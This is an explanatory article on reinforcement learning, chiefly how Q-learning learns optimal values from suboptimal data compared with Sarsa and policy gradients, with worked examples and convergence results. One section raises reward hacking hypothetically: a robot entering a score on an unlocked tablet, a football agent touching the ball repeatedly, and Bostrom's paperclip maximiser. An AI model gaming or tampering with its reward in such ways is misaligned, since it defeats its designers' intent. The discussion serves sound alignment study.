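# Learning optimal values from suboptimal behaviour: off-policy temporal-difference learning and the pursuit of reward

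## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for using numerical rewards to train an agent, which is a program or machine that takes actions. The agent acts and receives a reward, and a learning rule then makes actions with good consequences more likely. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Researchers have used these methods to train robots, programs that play backgammon and Atari video games, and, more recently, language models.

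Q-learning, one of the best-known of these methods, can learn the values of the best possible behaviour, meaning the reward it would earn, even if the agent behaves badly throughout training, so long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Chris Watkins introduced the method in 1989, and he and Peter Dayan published a proof of this property in 1992. It is much less clear whether an agent trained this way also comes to behave excellently, or to want the reward.

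### A robot that fetches lunch

Suppose an office sends a robot to fetch lunch for a worker. The robot can go to the canteen, which ends the trip with a meal, or cross the road to a market, where it can buy noodles or a sandwich. The worker then scores the meal: 5 for the canteen meal, 10 for noodles or 2 for the sandwich. Crossing the road earns nothing, and for simplicity we assume the score arrives when the robot buys the meal.

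The office door and the market are *states*, descriptions of the situation that contain everything relevant to what happens next. Crossing the road and buying noodles are *actions*, and the scores are *rewards*. Mathematicians call a problem built from these parts a Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and this robot was built with a poor one. At the door it chooses the canteen or the market with equal probability, and at the market it buys the sandwich nine times in ten.

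The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, noodles are worth 10 to a robot at the stall and 9 to a robot at the office door, one step earlier. A γ of 0 makes only the next reward count, while a γ close to 1 gives distant rewards nearly full weight. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, if the rewards are bounded.

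Two different numbers can now answer the question of how good it is to cross the road. The *policy value*, Q^π, is the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following policy π. The *optimal value*, Q*, is the expected return from taking the same action and then acting optimally:

Q^π(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Q*(s, a) = the largest Q^π(s, a) that any policy π can achieve

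For the robot and its factory policy the two come out as follows.

| State and action | Q^π | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Door: canteen | 5 | 5 |
| Door: cross to market | 2.52 | 9 |
| Market: noodles | 10 | 10 |
| Market: sandwich | 2 | 2 |

The robot buys noodles at the market one time in ten and a sandwich otherwise, so its expected score there is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which becomes 2.52 after discounting by one step. Crossing the road is therefore about half as good as the canteen under Q^π, but nearly twice as good under Q*. The market and the scores are the same in both columns, but Q* assumes the robot will buy noodles.

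The two columns agree wherever the action ends the trip, because the robot has no later choices to get wrong. The gap between them comes entirely from later choices, so Q^π can never exceed Q*. In a longer task, a poor policy has more chances to fall short.

Both quantities also have a recursive form, which relates the value of an action to the values available one step later. Writing s′ for the next state and a′ for an action there:

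Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γ × (average of Q^π(s′, a′) over the actions π would take)]

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ × (maximum of Q*(s′, a′) over all actions)]

The equation for Q* is the Bellman optimality equation. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal values are its only solution, so a condition covering a single step is enough to determine a quantity defined over an entire future. No policy appears in the equation, so Q* depends on the environment, the rewards and the discount factor, not on how the robot behaved in the past.

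A *greedy policy* always takes the action with the highest current value estimate. Acting greedily on Q* is optimal and needs no planning, because the values already account for later consequences. The robot crosses, buys noodles and collects a return of 9. Acting greedily on the Q^π column sends it to the canteen for a return of 5, which is better than the factory policy's average of 3.76 from the door but well below the optimal 9.

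### Learning the values from experience

Calculating the values in the table above required full knowledge of the scores and the robot's habits. A learner normally has neither and must estimate the values from trips. It could wait until each trip ends and average the returns that followed each action. *Temporal-difference learning* instead updates an estimate after every step. It moves the old estimate part of the way towards a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what will follow.

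Suppose the robot's current estimate for crossing the road is 3. It crosses, receives no reward, and reaches the market, where it estimates future reward at 6. The new figure for crossing is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The difference between 5.4 and 3 is the temporal-difference error, which gives the method its name. If the robot moves its estimate halfway towards the new figure, the estimate rises from 3 to 4.2, even though the robot has not yet received any reward.

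*Bootstrapping* means updating one value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. It lets a learner improve in the middle of a long task, or in a task that never ends. But errors in one estimate carry over into the other. If the 6 was too high, part of that error is now in the 4.2.

A learner can estimate "what will follow" in different ways, so the policy it learns about can differ from the one that produced its data. The *behaviour policy* produces the data, and the *target policy* is the one whose value the update estimates. *On-policy* learning evaluates or improves the behaviour policy itself, while *off-policy* learning evaluates or improves a different policy. Sarsa, a standard on-policy method, estimates what will follow using the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the value of the action that currently looks best, whichever action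 the agent takes.

The behaviour policy and the target policy can differ even when an agent learns only from its own actions. Q-learning agents commonly take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one in, say, a tenth of cases, to keep exploring. But they learn the values of a policy that always takes the action that looks best. The difference can also be much larger, as when engineers train an agent on logs from an old controller or human operators.

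Off-policy learning can estimate the value of any target policy, not just the optimal one, though discussions of Q-learning often link the two ideas. For example, someone could use the factory robot's trips to estimate the value of always buying the sandwich, by weighting each trip in proportion to how much likelier it would be under the sandwich policy. This is off-policy learning, but it yields Q^π for a poor policy. Q-learning is interesting here because it combines a maximum in its target with the ability to learn from other behaviour. However, no method can learn what the noodles are worth from a record in which no robot has ever bought them.

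Only some reinforcement learners keep values of this kind. A value-based learner stores an estimated value for each action in each state, in a table or a neural network, and adjusts those estimates towards new targets. A policy-gradient learner instead stores a policy, as adjustable parameters that set the probability of each action, and raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how well they turned out.

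In a common design, the numbers inside a policy-gradient learner are preferences rather than predictions. Only the differences between them matter, so adding 1,000 to every preference leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, whereas adding 1,000 to every entry in a table of values would make its predictions of lunch scores badly wrong. Many policy-gradient systems also train a value estimate to judge how well an action turned out, an arrangement Murphy calls actor–critic. Finding a value estimate in a system therefore does not show that the system is a Q-learner, or that the estimate is of Q*.

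### What "models reward-maximising behaviour" can mean

The question is whether value-based agents trained off-policy come to model reward-maximising behaviour, even from data that contain little of it, in a way that on-policy learners do not. "Models" is doing too much work in that sentence. It can mean any of these:

- *The learned values describe an optimal policy.* To check this, compare the agent's estimates with Q*, or at least see whether the highest estimates fall on optimal actions. How the agent behaves is irrelevant.
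- *The trained agent acts optimally.* To check this, run the agent and measure its return. How it arrives at its actions is irrelevant.
- *The agent pursues reward.* It chooses actions because of the reward it expects from them, including where reward and the intended task part. Good performance on the intended task cannot establish this by itself, since an agent that cared only about the task might perform just as well.

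The lunch robot can satisfy the claim about values and fail the other two. Suppose it runs Q-learning while the factory policy still controls its movements. Over many lunches it will try every action, and its estimates will settle on the values in the table's Q* column (5, 9, 10 and 2), which describe the ideal trip. But it will still toss a coin at the door and buy the sandwich nine times in ten, earning an average of 3.76 out of a possible 9. It also isn't pursuing reward, because its estimates have no influence on what it does.

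Engineers usually switch the robot to the greedy policy once the values are good enough, and it then crosses the road and comes back with noodles every day. It now acts optimally as well. Whether it also pursues reward is disputed. On one view, choosing the action with the highest expected reward simply is pursuing reward. On another, the values were learned over ordinary lunch trips and may work in practice as a disposition to fetch noodles.

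Changing the situation could distinguish the two. If the tablet were left unlocked in the corridor, the robot could enter a 10 without fetching anything. An agent that pursued the score and understood the tablet would use it, while an agent that pursued good lunches would roll past. A month of fetching noodles is consistent with both, and the table from the earlier trips has no entry for typing on a tablet.

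The field's usual vocabulary makes these readings easy to confuse. Murphy writes, as textbooks generally do, that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. This is the standard by which a designer will judge a policy, and an agent can meet or miss it without having any attitude to reward. Murphy also discusses the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal, and remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not establish which signal, if any, a particular trained agent is maximising.

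This matters to people who work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because reward functions are often wrong. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a more drastic case, in which a machine is rewarded for the number of paperclips and its optimal policy is to turn the world into a paperclip factory. Acting optimally for the given reward is enough to cause this sort of harm. What an agent pursues also matters for predicting its behaviour, because someone who knows only that it did well in training cannot say what it will do when a new way of getting reward appears.

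The worry is greater when an agent learns from poor data. Suppose the robot can knock the tablet, and the factory policy does so by accident on one visit to the desk in a hundred, entering a score of 100. The accident adds roughly one point to Q^π for approaching the desk, since the policy will seldom repeat it. Q* for approaching the desk is 90, because an optimal policy would knock the tablet every time. A developer who read the log would see a robot that fetches lunch rather badly and occasionally has a collision. An off-policy learner trained on that log could learn values that rank the collision above every available lunch. An on-policy learner might reach the same ranking if it kept improving its policy and kept bumping into the tablet.

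## How a maximising target values choices the agent did not make

Sarsa and Q-learning differ in a single term. Both move the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [target − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. The lunch robot moved its estimate halfway, so its α was 0.5. The rules differ in how they estimate what will follow when computing the target. Expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa, averages over the actions a policy might take next.

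| Method | What the update uses | Whose next action counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′) | The action the agent really took next |
| Expected Sarsa | r + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions π would take) | The mix of actions that policy π would choose |
| Q-learning | r + γ × (maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions) | The best-looking action, whether or not the agent took it |
| Policy gradient | The return G that followed the action | Every action the agent really took afterwards |

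For the policy gradient, write θ for the policy's parameters and b for a baseline, usually an estimate of the average return from that state. The update is then:

θ ← θ + α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely. The update raises the action's probability if the return was above the baseline and lowers it if the return was below. Since G includes the rewards from the rest of the episode, the update also depends on what the agent did after taking the action.

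*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, distinguishes on-policy from off-policy methods by whether the update depends on the agent's next action. Q-learning's update does not, so it is off-policy. Expected Sarsa averages the values of the possible next actions under a policy π. It is on-policy if π produced the data and off-policy otherwise. If π is the greedy policy, the average equals the maximum and Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning.

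### Where the rules came from

In *Turing Award 2025*, a short memoir, Watkins recalls flying home from a conference in 1987 with a paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson, which described a simple algorithm that learned to balance a pole. He wanted a theory that explained why it worked, and found one in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a set of methods for calculating optimal policies from the values of later states. Those methods needed a complete description of the environment. Watkins asked what a small animal could learn if it lived inside such a problem, meeting one state at a time without knowing the problem's structure. This led him to a family of possible algorithms, from which he chose the simplest, one-step Q-learning. His thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), presents reinforcement learning as incremental dynamic programming from experience. The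 maximum in the Q-learning target is the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation, with one observed step in place of the average over all possible next states.

Five years later, Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced the rule now called Sarsa. They tried several rules for training neural networks to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal, and reported that the new one was more robust than the standard Q-learning update. They called it Modified Connectionist Q-Learning, at a time when "Q-learning" could cover more than one rule. Bradtke, for instance, distinguished two forms of Q-learning and called Watkins's version "optimizing Q-learning". Sutton later supplied the name Sarsa, after the five items the rule uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action.

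### One junction and two sets of trips

A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter when the data stay the same. In state S, an agent can stop, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or go, which gives no reward and leads to state B. At B, turning left gives a reward of 10 and turning right gives 0, and both end the episode. Some episodes start in a third state, C, where the only action leads to B with no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

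Suppose we have a log of old trips. Agents that went from S to B always turned right. An equal number of agents reached B from C, and they always turned left. A few agents at S stopped there. Every method learns from this log that stopping at S is worth 2, turning left at B is worth 10 and turning right there is worth 0. The methods assign different values to going from S to B.

| Method | Value of "go" at S | Better-looking action at S |
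|---|---|---|
| Averaged returns | 0 | Stop |
| Sarsa | 0 | Stop |
| Expected Sarsa, with π pooled from the log | 4.5 | Go |
| Q-learning | 9 | Go |

Averaging the returns gives 0 because every trip that went from S earned nothing. Sarsa also gives 0, since the next action after going was always "right", so every target was 0 + 0.9 × 0. Expected Sarsa requires a policy at B, and the pooled log has equally many left and right turns, so the average value there is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, or 4.5 after discounting. Q-learning uses the larger of 10 and 0, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9.

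No trip in the log went from S to the 10, but an agent that acts greedily on the Q-learning values will go, turn left at B and collect a return of 9. The Expected Sarsa values lead to the same trip, although 4.5 understates its return because it is the value for an agent that tosses a coin at B. An agent that acts greedily on the Sarsa values stops at S and takes the 2.

Sarsa does this badly only because the log mixes two habits. If one coin-tossing agent had made all the trips, it would have turned left on half of its trips from S, and Sarsa and the averaged returns would both have given 4.5, while Q-learning would still have given 9.

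The estimate for "go" reaches 9 only after the estimate for "left" has reached 10. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 1 and the trips from S come first. The first target for "go" is then 0, because the estimates at B are still 0. After a trip from C raises "left" to 10, reusing an old trip from S raises "go" to 9. In a longer task, value spreads back from state to state in the same way. Watkins illustrates this with a half-trained Q-learner on a grid of 500 by 500 squares, where high values spread outwards from the target square while the agent still follows suboptimal paths elsewhere.

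### Joining parts of different episodes

Researchers call this trajectory stitching, a trajectory being the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as combining good parts of different trajectories into a policy better than any single one of them. Bootstrapping joins the trajectories, because the update for the trip from S uses the estimates at state B, which trips from C have also updated. The maximum then selects the best of the futures available from B. Expected Sarsa also joins the trips, which is how it gets from 0 to 4.5, but it averages the good ending with the bad one.

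Methods that learn from whole episodes can miss such combinations. One of them, return-conditioned supervised learning, trains a model to predict an agent's action from the state and the return that followed, then conditions it on a high return to choose actions. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two recorded trajectories from the same starting state and no discounting. One starts by moving up and has a return of 5, while the other starts by moving right and has a return of 6. The return-conditioned model moves right because 6 is the higher recorded return. But moving up gives a reward of 3 and leads to a state where the best recorded continuation has a return of 4. A Q-function therefore values moving up at 7, a return that neither trajectory achieved.

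*Q-WSL* (2024) describes almost the same situation for agents that must reach different goals. Two recorded trajectories pass through a shared "hub state" before reaching different goals. A method that imitates recorded actions, with more weight on the successful ones, has no example of getting from the first trajectory's start to the second's goal. Q-learning can find this route because its two halves meet at the hub.

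Joining steps from different episodes matters most when the data come from nearly random behaviour. An agent that chooses uniformly among four actions for ten steps has about one chance in a million of making any particular sequence of choices. A log of its behaviour will therefore probably not contain a complete optimal episode, but it may well contain every step of one, scattered over many episodes. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) makes this argument about scheduling problems, using an off-policy learner trained on random solutions. The random policy's best solutions had an average gap of 28.16% (smaller is better), while a single greedy run of the trained policy had a gap of 10.68%. The paper describes its results as consistent with stitching, which seems about right, because the learner also used a neural network, which can carry values between similar states, and the random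 data worked well partly because they included steps close to good solutions.

*Digi-Q* (2025) gives a single example of this in an agent trained to operate a device. One recorded attempt completed the task with many redundant actions, and another wasted no actions but failed. After training, the agent completed the task by the most efficient route, which neither attempt had followed. According to the paper, imitation alone could not in theory learn an optimal policy from such data. Imitation can still produce an optimal trip by luck. An agent that copied the pooled action frequencies in our log would turn left at B half the time, even after starting from S, but nothing in its training would make it turn left more often.

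All of this holds only if B is the same state whether the agent arrives from S or from C. Suppose the left turn at B leads through a locked door, and agents coming from C have picked up the key on the way. If the log does not record who has a key, it is unchanged, and Q-learning still assigns a value of 9 to going from S to B. The agent then goes to B and finds the door locked, so the true value of going is 0, which is the value Sarsa estimated.

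*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes between counterfactual and causal readings of an off-policy estimate. The estimate is counterfactual if it concerns what would happen under the target policy instead of the behaviour policy. Reading it causally requires further assumptions, in particular that the recorded history accounts for whatever influenced both the choices and their outcomes. A true Markov state satisfies this by definition, but the variables recorded in a real log may not form one.

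### Credit from the agent's own habits

Suppose a policy-gradient learner is in the same world, with no log and no key, and starts every trip at S. At first it goes half the time, and at B it turns left one time in ten. Going earns 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 0.9 on average and stopping earns 2, so the learner's average return is 1.45. Stopping earns 0.55 more than this average, and going earns 0.55 less. On average, the updates therefore make going less likely, even though going and then turning left is the best choice in this world.

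Learning starts to favour going to B once the learner turns left there often enough. If it turns left with probability p, going to B earns 9p, which exceeds 2 when p is above 2/9, about 22%. The learner improves at B because a left turn there earns 10 against an average of 1, but it has to improve enough before it stops going there.

We can calculate the outcome if the learner stores one preference per action, converts preferences into probabilities with a softmax and takes very small steps along the exact average gradient. From the starting point above, the probability of going dips from 50% to a little over 40%, then climbs towards 100%. If the learner instead starts by turning left one time in a hundred, the probability of going falls below one in a million before it starts to rise. It still recovers eventually under these assumptions, but a learner that samples its trips would spend its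 training stopping at S.

A Q-learner also has to try the left turn, but one try is enough here because the rewards are fixed. With α at 1, a single left turn raises the estimate for "left" to 10. The next time the agent goes from S, the estimate for going rises to 9, however rarely the agent turns left. With noisy rewards, the maximum can also select an estimate that is too high because of a lucky result.

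Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, describe the same kind of on-policy credit in a language model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. The model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. A longer completion, "party at Chuck-E-Cheese", would earn 2. But if the model seldom continues "party" that way, the average reward after "party" is lower than the model's current average, and training makes "party" rarer. Turner and Einhorn conclude that PPO penalises exploration, because it updates against actions that are not known to beat the value of the current policy.

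Commenters on the post objected to part of this diagnosis. One argued that the problem is exploration in general, not the way PPO estimates advantages (how much better an action did than expected). This is partly right, since a Q-learner that had never seen the Chuck-E-Cheese completion would not value it either. But after the first sighting, the maximum passes the full value of the discovery back to "party", while on-policy credit passes it back in proportion to how often the model repeats the completion.

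The post's experiment doesn't settle how often this matters. Einhorn trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Ordinary PPO immediately found the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The post's proposed replacement for the PPO update gave inconsistent results and tended to drift towards choosing each move with equal probability. The better strategy was easy to find by chance in that game, so the policy gradient didn't get stuck on a worse one. Turner later added that he had come to think reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible than he had supposed for language models collapsing onto a few outputs.

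### Old data without a maximum

Q-learning's ability to use old data is easy to confuse with its use of a maximum, because the best-known systems have both. The old data comes from *experience replay*, in which the agent stores each step in a buffer as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and later learns from random batches of these steps. Liu's *Q-Learning and Value-Based RL* describes how this works in the deep Q-network, or DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. The agent acts with some exploration, stores the step, samples a batch, computes the maximising targets and adjusts the network towards them. Replay lets the agent learn from each step many times and reduces the correlation between successive training examples.

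Old steps remain usable because the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the action, not on the policy that chose the action. The buffer also does not need to record what the agent did next, since the maximum covers every possible next action. Sarsa does need the next action, and in an old record that action was chosen by an old policy. We can run Sarsa over a log, as we did above, but the values then describe the behaviour in the log, not that of the agent that is now learning. This is why *Learning to Play* reserves fixed databases of past behaviour for off-policy methods.

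Still, a replay buffer does not make a learner maximise. Murphy notes that an agent can use its buffer to learn a policy, a value function or a model of the world. The two ingredients combine freely:

| | Average over a policy's choices | Maximum over actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data from the current policy | Sarsa; ordinary policy gradient | Q-learning that updates after each step and keeps no buffer |
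| Old data or another agent's data | Expected Sarsa with a buffer; policy gradient with importance weights | Q-learning with a buffer or a fixed log |

*Importance weighting*, the method that could value the sandwich policy from the factory robot's trips, lets a policy gradient use old data. It multiplies each recorded return by a product of probability ratios, one for each step:

ρ = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

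Here π is the target policy and b is now the behaviour policy. The learner does not need a model of the environment, because the environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

Suppose the policy-gradient learner from the last example has old trips from a time when it turned left at B half the time. It now turns left one time in ten. In the trips where it chose "go" at S, each left turn gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each right turn gets 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted returns are 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and 1.8 × 0 = 0. Since the two kinds of trip are equally common, they average 0.9, which is the value fresh data would have given. The correction makes the old trips usable, but the learner still lowers the probability of "go" because 0.9 is less than 2. To get 9, it would have to evaluate a policy that always turns left.

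Importance weighting doesn't help with the original log either, because every trip from S in that log earned 0, and 0 multiplied by any weight is still 0. Only a method that bootstraps at B can use what happened at B on the trips from C.

Blackjack provides a larger example of off-policy learning without a maximum. In one textbook test, the player holds an ace and a two against a dealer showing a two, and the data come from a player who draws or sticks at random. The target policy, which sticks only on 20 or 21, loses an average of about 0.277 of a bet per game from this position. Importance weighting closely approximated that figure after 1,000 random games. However, the weights can make estimates unreliable, because a product of many ratios can become enormous. In another textbook problem, where the true answer is 1, simple importance-weighted estimates had still not settled after millions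 of episodes.

The maximum also replaces fewer of the behaviour policy's choices when the learner waits longer before applying it. Many systems use multi-step targets, which add up several observed rewards before bootstrapping, so that rewards affect earlier values sooner. Liu points out that the intermediate rewards come from the behaviour policy's actions, so the target is exact only if those actions match the target policy. In our log, a two-step target for "go" includes the recorded right turn, after which the trip ends. No action remains to maximise over, so the value of going drops from 9 to 0. Engineers look only a few steps ahead, use recent data, add importance weights or accept the error.

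### Walking along a cliff

An agent that learns from the maximum can earn less reward if it goes on exploring. The standard demonstration is cliff walking, which takes place on a rectangular grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the rest of the bottom row is a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right. Each move loses 1 point, but stepping onto a cliff square loses 100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. Both learners choose the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

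Q-learning learned the values of the optimal policy, which follows the edge of the cliff because that is the shortest route. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Over 500 episodes, after the early learning, the Q-learning agent earned less reward per episode than the Sarsa agent because its random moves occasionally took it over the edge.

The detour is worthwhile because random moves make the edge dangerous. A random move has one chance in four of being "down", so an agent on the edge falls off on 2.5% of its steps. At 100 points a fall, that adds an average loss of 2.5 points to a step that would otherwise lose 1, before counting the walk back. Sarsa's targets include these falls because they use the action the agent actually took, so Sarsa learns low values for the squares beside the cliff. Q-learning also records the −100 for stepping off the edge, but its target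 for arriving at an edge square uses the best action available there, which is never to step off. It therefore values the edge squares as if the agent made no random moves, although the agent still makes them.

On the same grid, Expected Sarsa earned more reward than Sarsa and Q-learning over the first 100 episodes at every learning rate tested. Like Sarsa, it accounts for the random moves, but it averages over the possible next moves instead of using only the one taken, which makes its targets less noisy. If the experimenters had gradually reduced the rate of random moves to zero, Sarsa and Q-learning would both have ended up on the edge path, because that path is risky only when the agent moves at random.

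## When on-policy and off-policy learners reach the same values

Sarsa and Q-learning converge to the same values in the cliff-walking task once the agent stops making random moves. The same is true in every other finite Markov decision process, if the learner keeps its values in a table and meets some conditions on exploration and step size. Q-learning is therefore not the only method that can learn Q*. Policy-gradient methods can also reach optimal behaviour in the limit, under different conditions. The methods differ in how well the agent must behave before its values become correct, and they can converge to different results when the environment violates the assumptions behind the convergence theorems.

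### Why the errors shrink

Suppose for a moment that a learner knows the world and can update every entry in its table at once. Write T for one such sweep, which replaces each entry with the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, computed from the old table. Q* is the only table that T leaves unchanged. If we apply T to any two tables, the largest difference between them shrinks at least by the factor γ:

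max |TQ₁ − TQ₂| ≤ γ × max |Q₁ − Q₂|

An operation with this property is a contraction. The rewards are the same on both sides and cancel. Averaging over next states cannot increase the largest difference. Taking a maximum cannot increase it either, because if no entry differs by more than 7, neither do the two maxima. Discounting then multiplies the remaining difference by γ.

This works even when the wrong action has the highest estimated value. Suppose the lunch robot values noodles at 7 and the sandwich at 9, when the true values are 10 and 2, so the errors are 3 and 7. The sandwich is the wrong choice, but its estimate of 9 is only 1 away from the correct maximum of 10. The new estimate for crossing the road is therefore 8.1 instead of 9, an error of 0.9.

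If one of the two tables is Q*, the inequality implies that each sweep brings the other closer to it. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to cut the largest error by a factor of 100, whatever the starting table. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 sweeps.

An update that averages over the choices of a fixed policy is also a contraction, and the table it leaves unchanged is Q^π. So both kinds of update converge because they are contractions, and the term for the next action determines the values each converges to.

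### What Q-learning needs

A real learner doesn't know the world and sees one step at a time, which is the case that Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof covers. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove a more general theorem that covers Q-learning and Sarsa together. For Q-learning in an ordinary Markov decision process it requires the following:

- The learner keeps a table with a separate entry for each of finitely many state–action pairs, and the rewards are bounded, though they may be random.
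- The agent visits every pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes α add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The estimates then converge to Q* with probability 1.

A step size of 1/n on the nth visit to a pair meets the last condition. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the estimate can reach the correct value from any starting point. The squares add up to a finite total, about 1.64, so random errors average out. A constant step size of 0.5 fails because random rewards would keep the estimate fluctuating indefinitely.

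The proof, in the appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tracks the error in each table entry, meaning its difference from the target value. When an entry is updated, its new error is 1 − α times its old error plus α times the error of a new sample. By the same contraction property, the sample's average error is at most γ times the largest error in the table. The remaining error is noise, which averages out as the step size α decreases.

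None of these conditions requires the agent to act well. Even the factory robot meets the second one, because its policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

### Sarsa gets there by behaving well

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues proved in 2000 that Sarsa also converges to Q*, provided the agent's policy becomes greedy in the limit. The proof works the same way with one extra term, the difference between the value of the action the agent takes next and the value of the greedy action. If exploration falls to zero, the extra term does too, and Sarsa's target becomes the same as Q-learning's.

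The agent must also keep trying every action for ever, even as its exploration fades. It can do both by exploring with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state. That probability goes to zero, but the expected number of random moves still grows without limit. With probability 1/n², the agent would make fewer than two random moves per state on average and eventually stop exploring.

At the junction from the previous section, Sarsa's values change as exploration fades. Suppose that turning right at B gives a reward of −200 instead of 0. An agent that explores 10% of the time, choosing between left and right at random, turns right on 5% of its visits. Being at B is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so Sarsa's value for "go" is −0.45, and the agent prefers to stop for its reward of 2. When exploration drops below about 7.4%, "go" becomes worth more than "stop", and its value rises towards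 9 as exploration approaches zero. Q-learning's value for "go" moves towards 9 from the start. If exploration stayed at 10% forever, Sarsa's values would settle on those of the best policy that explores that often.

An on-policy learner can reach the same values as Q-learning, but only by becoming a nearly optimal agent. If the factory policy keeps control of the lunch robot, Sarsa's estimates converge to the Q^π column instead. Q-learning, unlike Sarsa, can learn optimal values without optimal behaviour, which is the part of the original claim about off-policy learning that the theorems support.

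### Policy gradients reach the optimum too, sometimes very slowly

For a long time the usual guarantee for policy gradient methods was only that they reach a point where the gradient is zero, and the policy at that point need not be good. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that if a softmax learner with one preference per state and action follows the exact gradient, its value in every state converges to the optimal value.

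The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, which is 0.000125 when γ is 0.9. It also assumes that trips begin in every state with some positive probability. The formula for the gradient shows why the last assumption helps:

gradient for the preference for a in s = [1/(1 − γ)] × d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of its time that the agent spends in state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a over the policy's average there. If the agent rarely reaches a state or rarely takes an excellent action there, the update barely raises that action's probability. If some of the policy-gradient learner's trips at the junction had started at B, it would have learned to turn left however rarely it went there from S, and "go" would then have started to look good. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether convergence holds in general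 without this assumption.

They also show how small a gradient can get. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states with four actions available along the way and a reward only at the far end. The agent always starts at the same place, and the learner's parameters are the action probabilities. If the policy gives the right action a probability below one quarter in every state, which is not extreme, then for H = 600 and the example's discount factor, their bound puts the size of the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹. Following this gradient would barely change the policy, even though its value is at least 75 short of the optimum.

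Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that ordinary softmax policy gradient can be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) later proved that the shortfall in value shrinks at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Both can be true because the constant multiplying 1/t can be enormous in a large problem.

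Changing the update can remove much of the difficulty. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that the factors d(s) and π(a | s) drop out, and each preference changes in proportion to the advantage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within ε of the optimal value after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states or actions. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates. However, the result assumes the learner has the exact advantage in every state, including states it almost never visits. An agent learning from its own experience would have to visit those states to estimate their advantages, so the result leaves out exploration, which accounts for much of the difference between the methods in practice.

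### What is equivalent about Q-learning and policy gradients

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) found a closer connection between the two families in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. The equivalence holds for a modified problem and under a specific way of collecting data, so it doesn't mean that there is no difference between learning values and learning a policy.

The modification penalises the agent for straying from a reference policy. At every step the agent loses reward equal to the temperature τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its action probabilities are from those of the reference policy. If the reference policy chooses uniformly at random, this amounts to a bonus for keeping its choices random, which researchers call entropy regularisation.

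With a penalty like this the best policy is no longer greedy. It takes each action with a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(Q/τ), which makes it a Boltzmann policy. The hard maximum in the Q-learning target gives way to a soft one:

V(s) = τ × log(average of exp(Q(s, a)/τ) over the reference policy's actions)

At junction B, the original values are 10 for left and 0 for right. With a uniform reference policy, the soft maximum ranges from their average, 5, to their maximum, 10, both of which appeared earlier.

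| Temperature τ | Soft maximum at B | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 9.31 | 99.995% |
| 10 | 6.20 | 73% |
| Very large | 5 | 50% |

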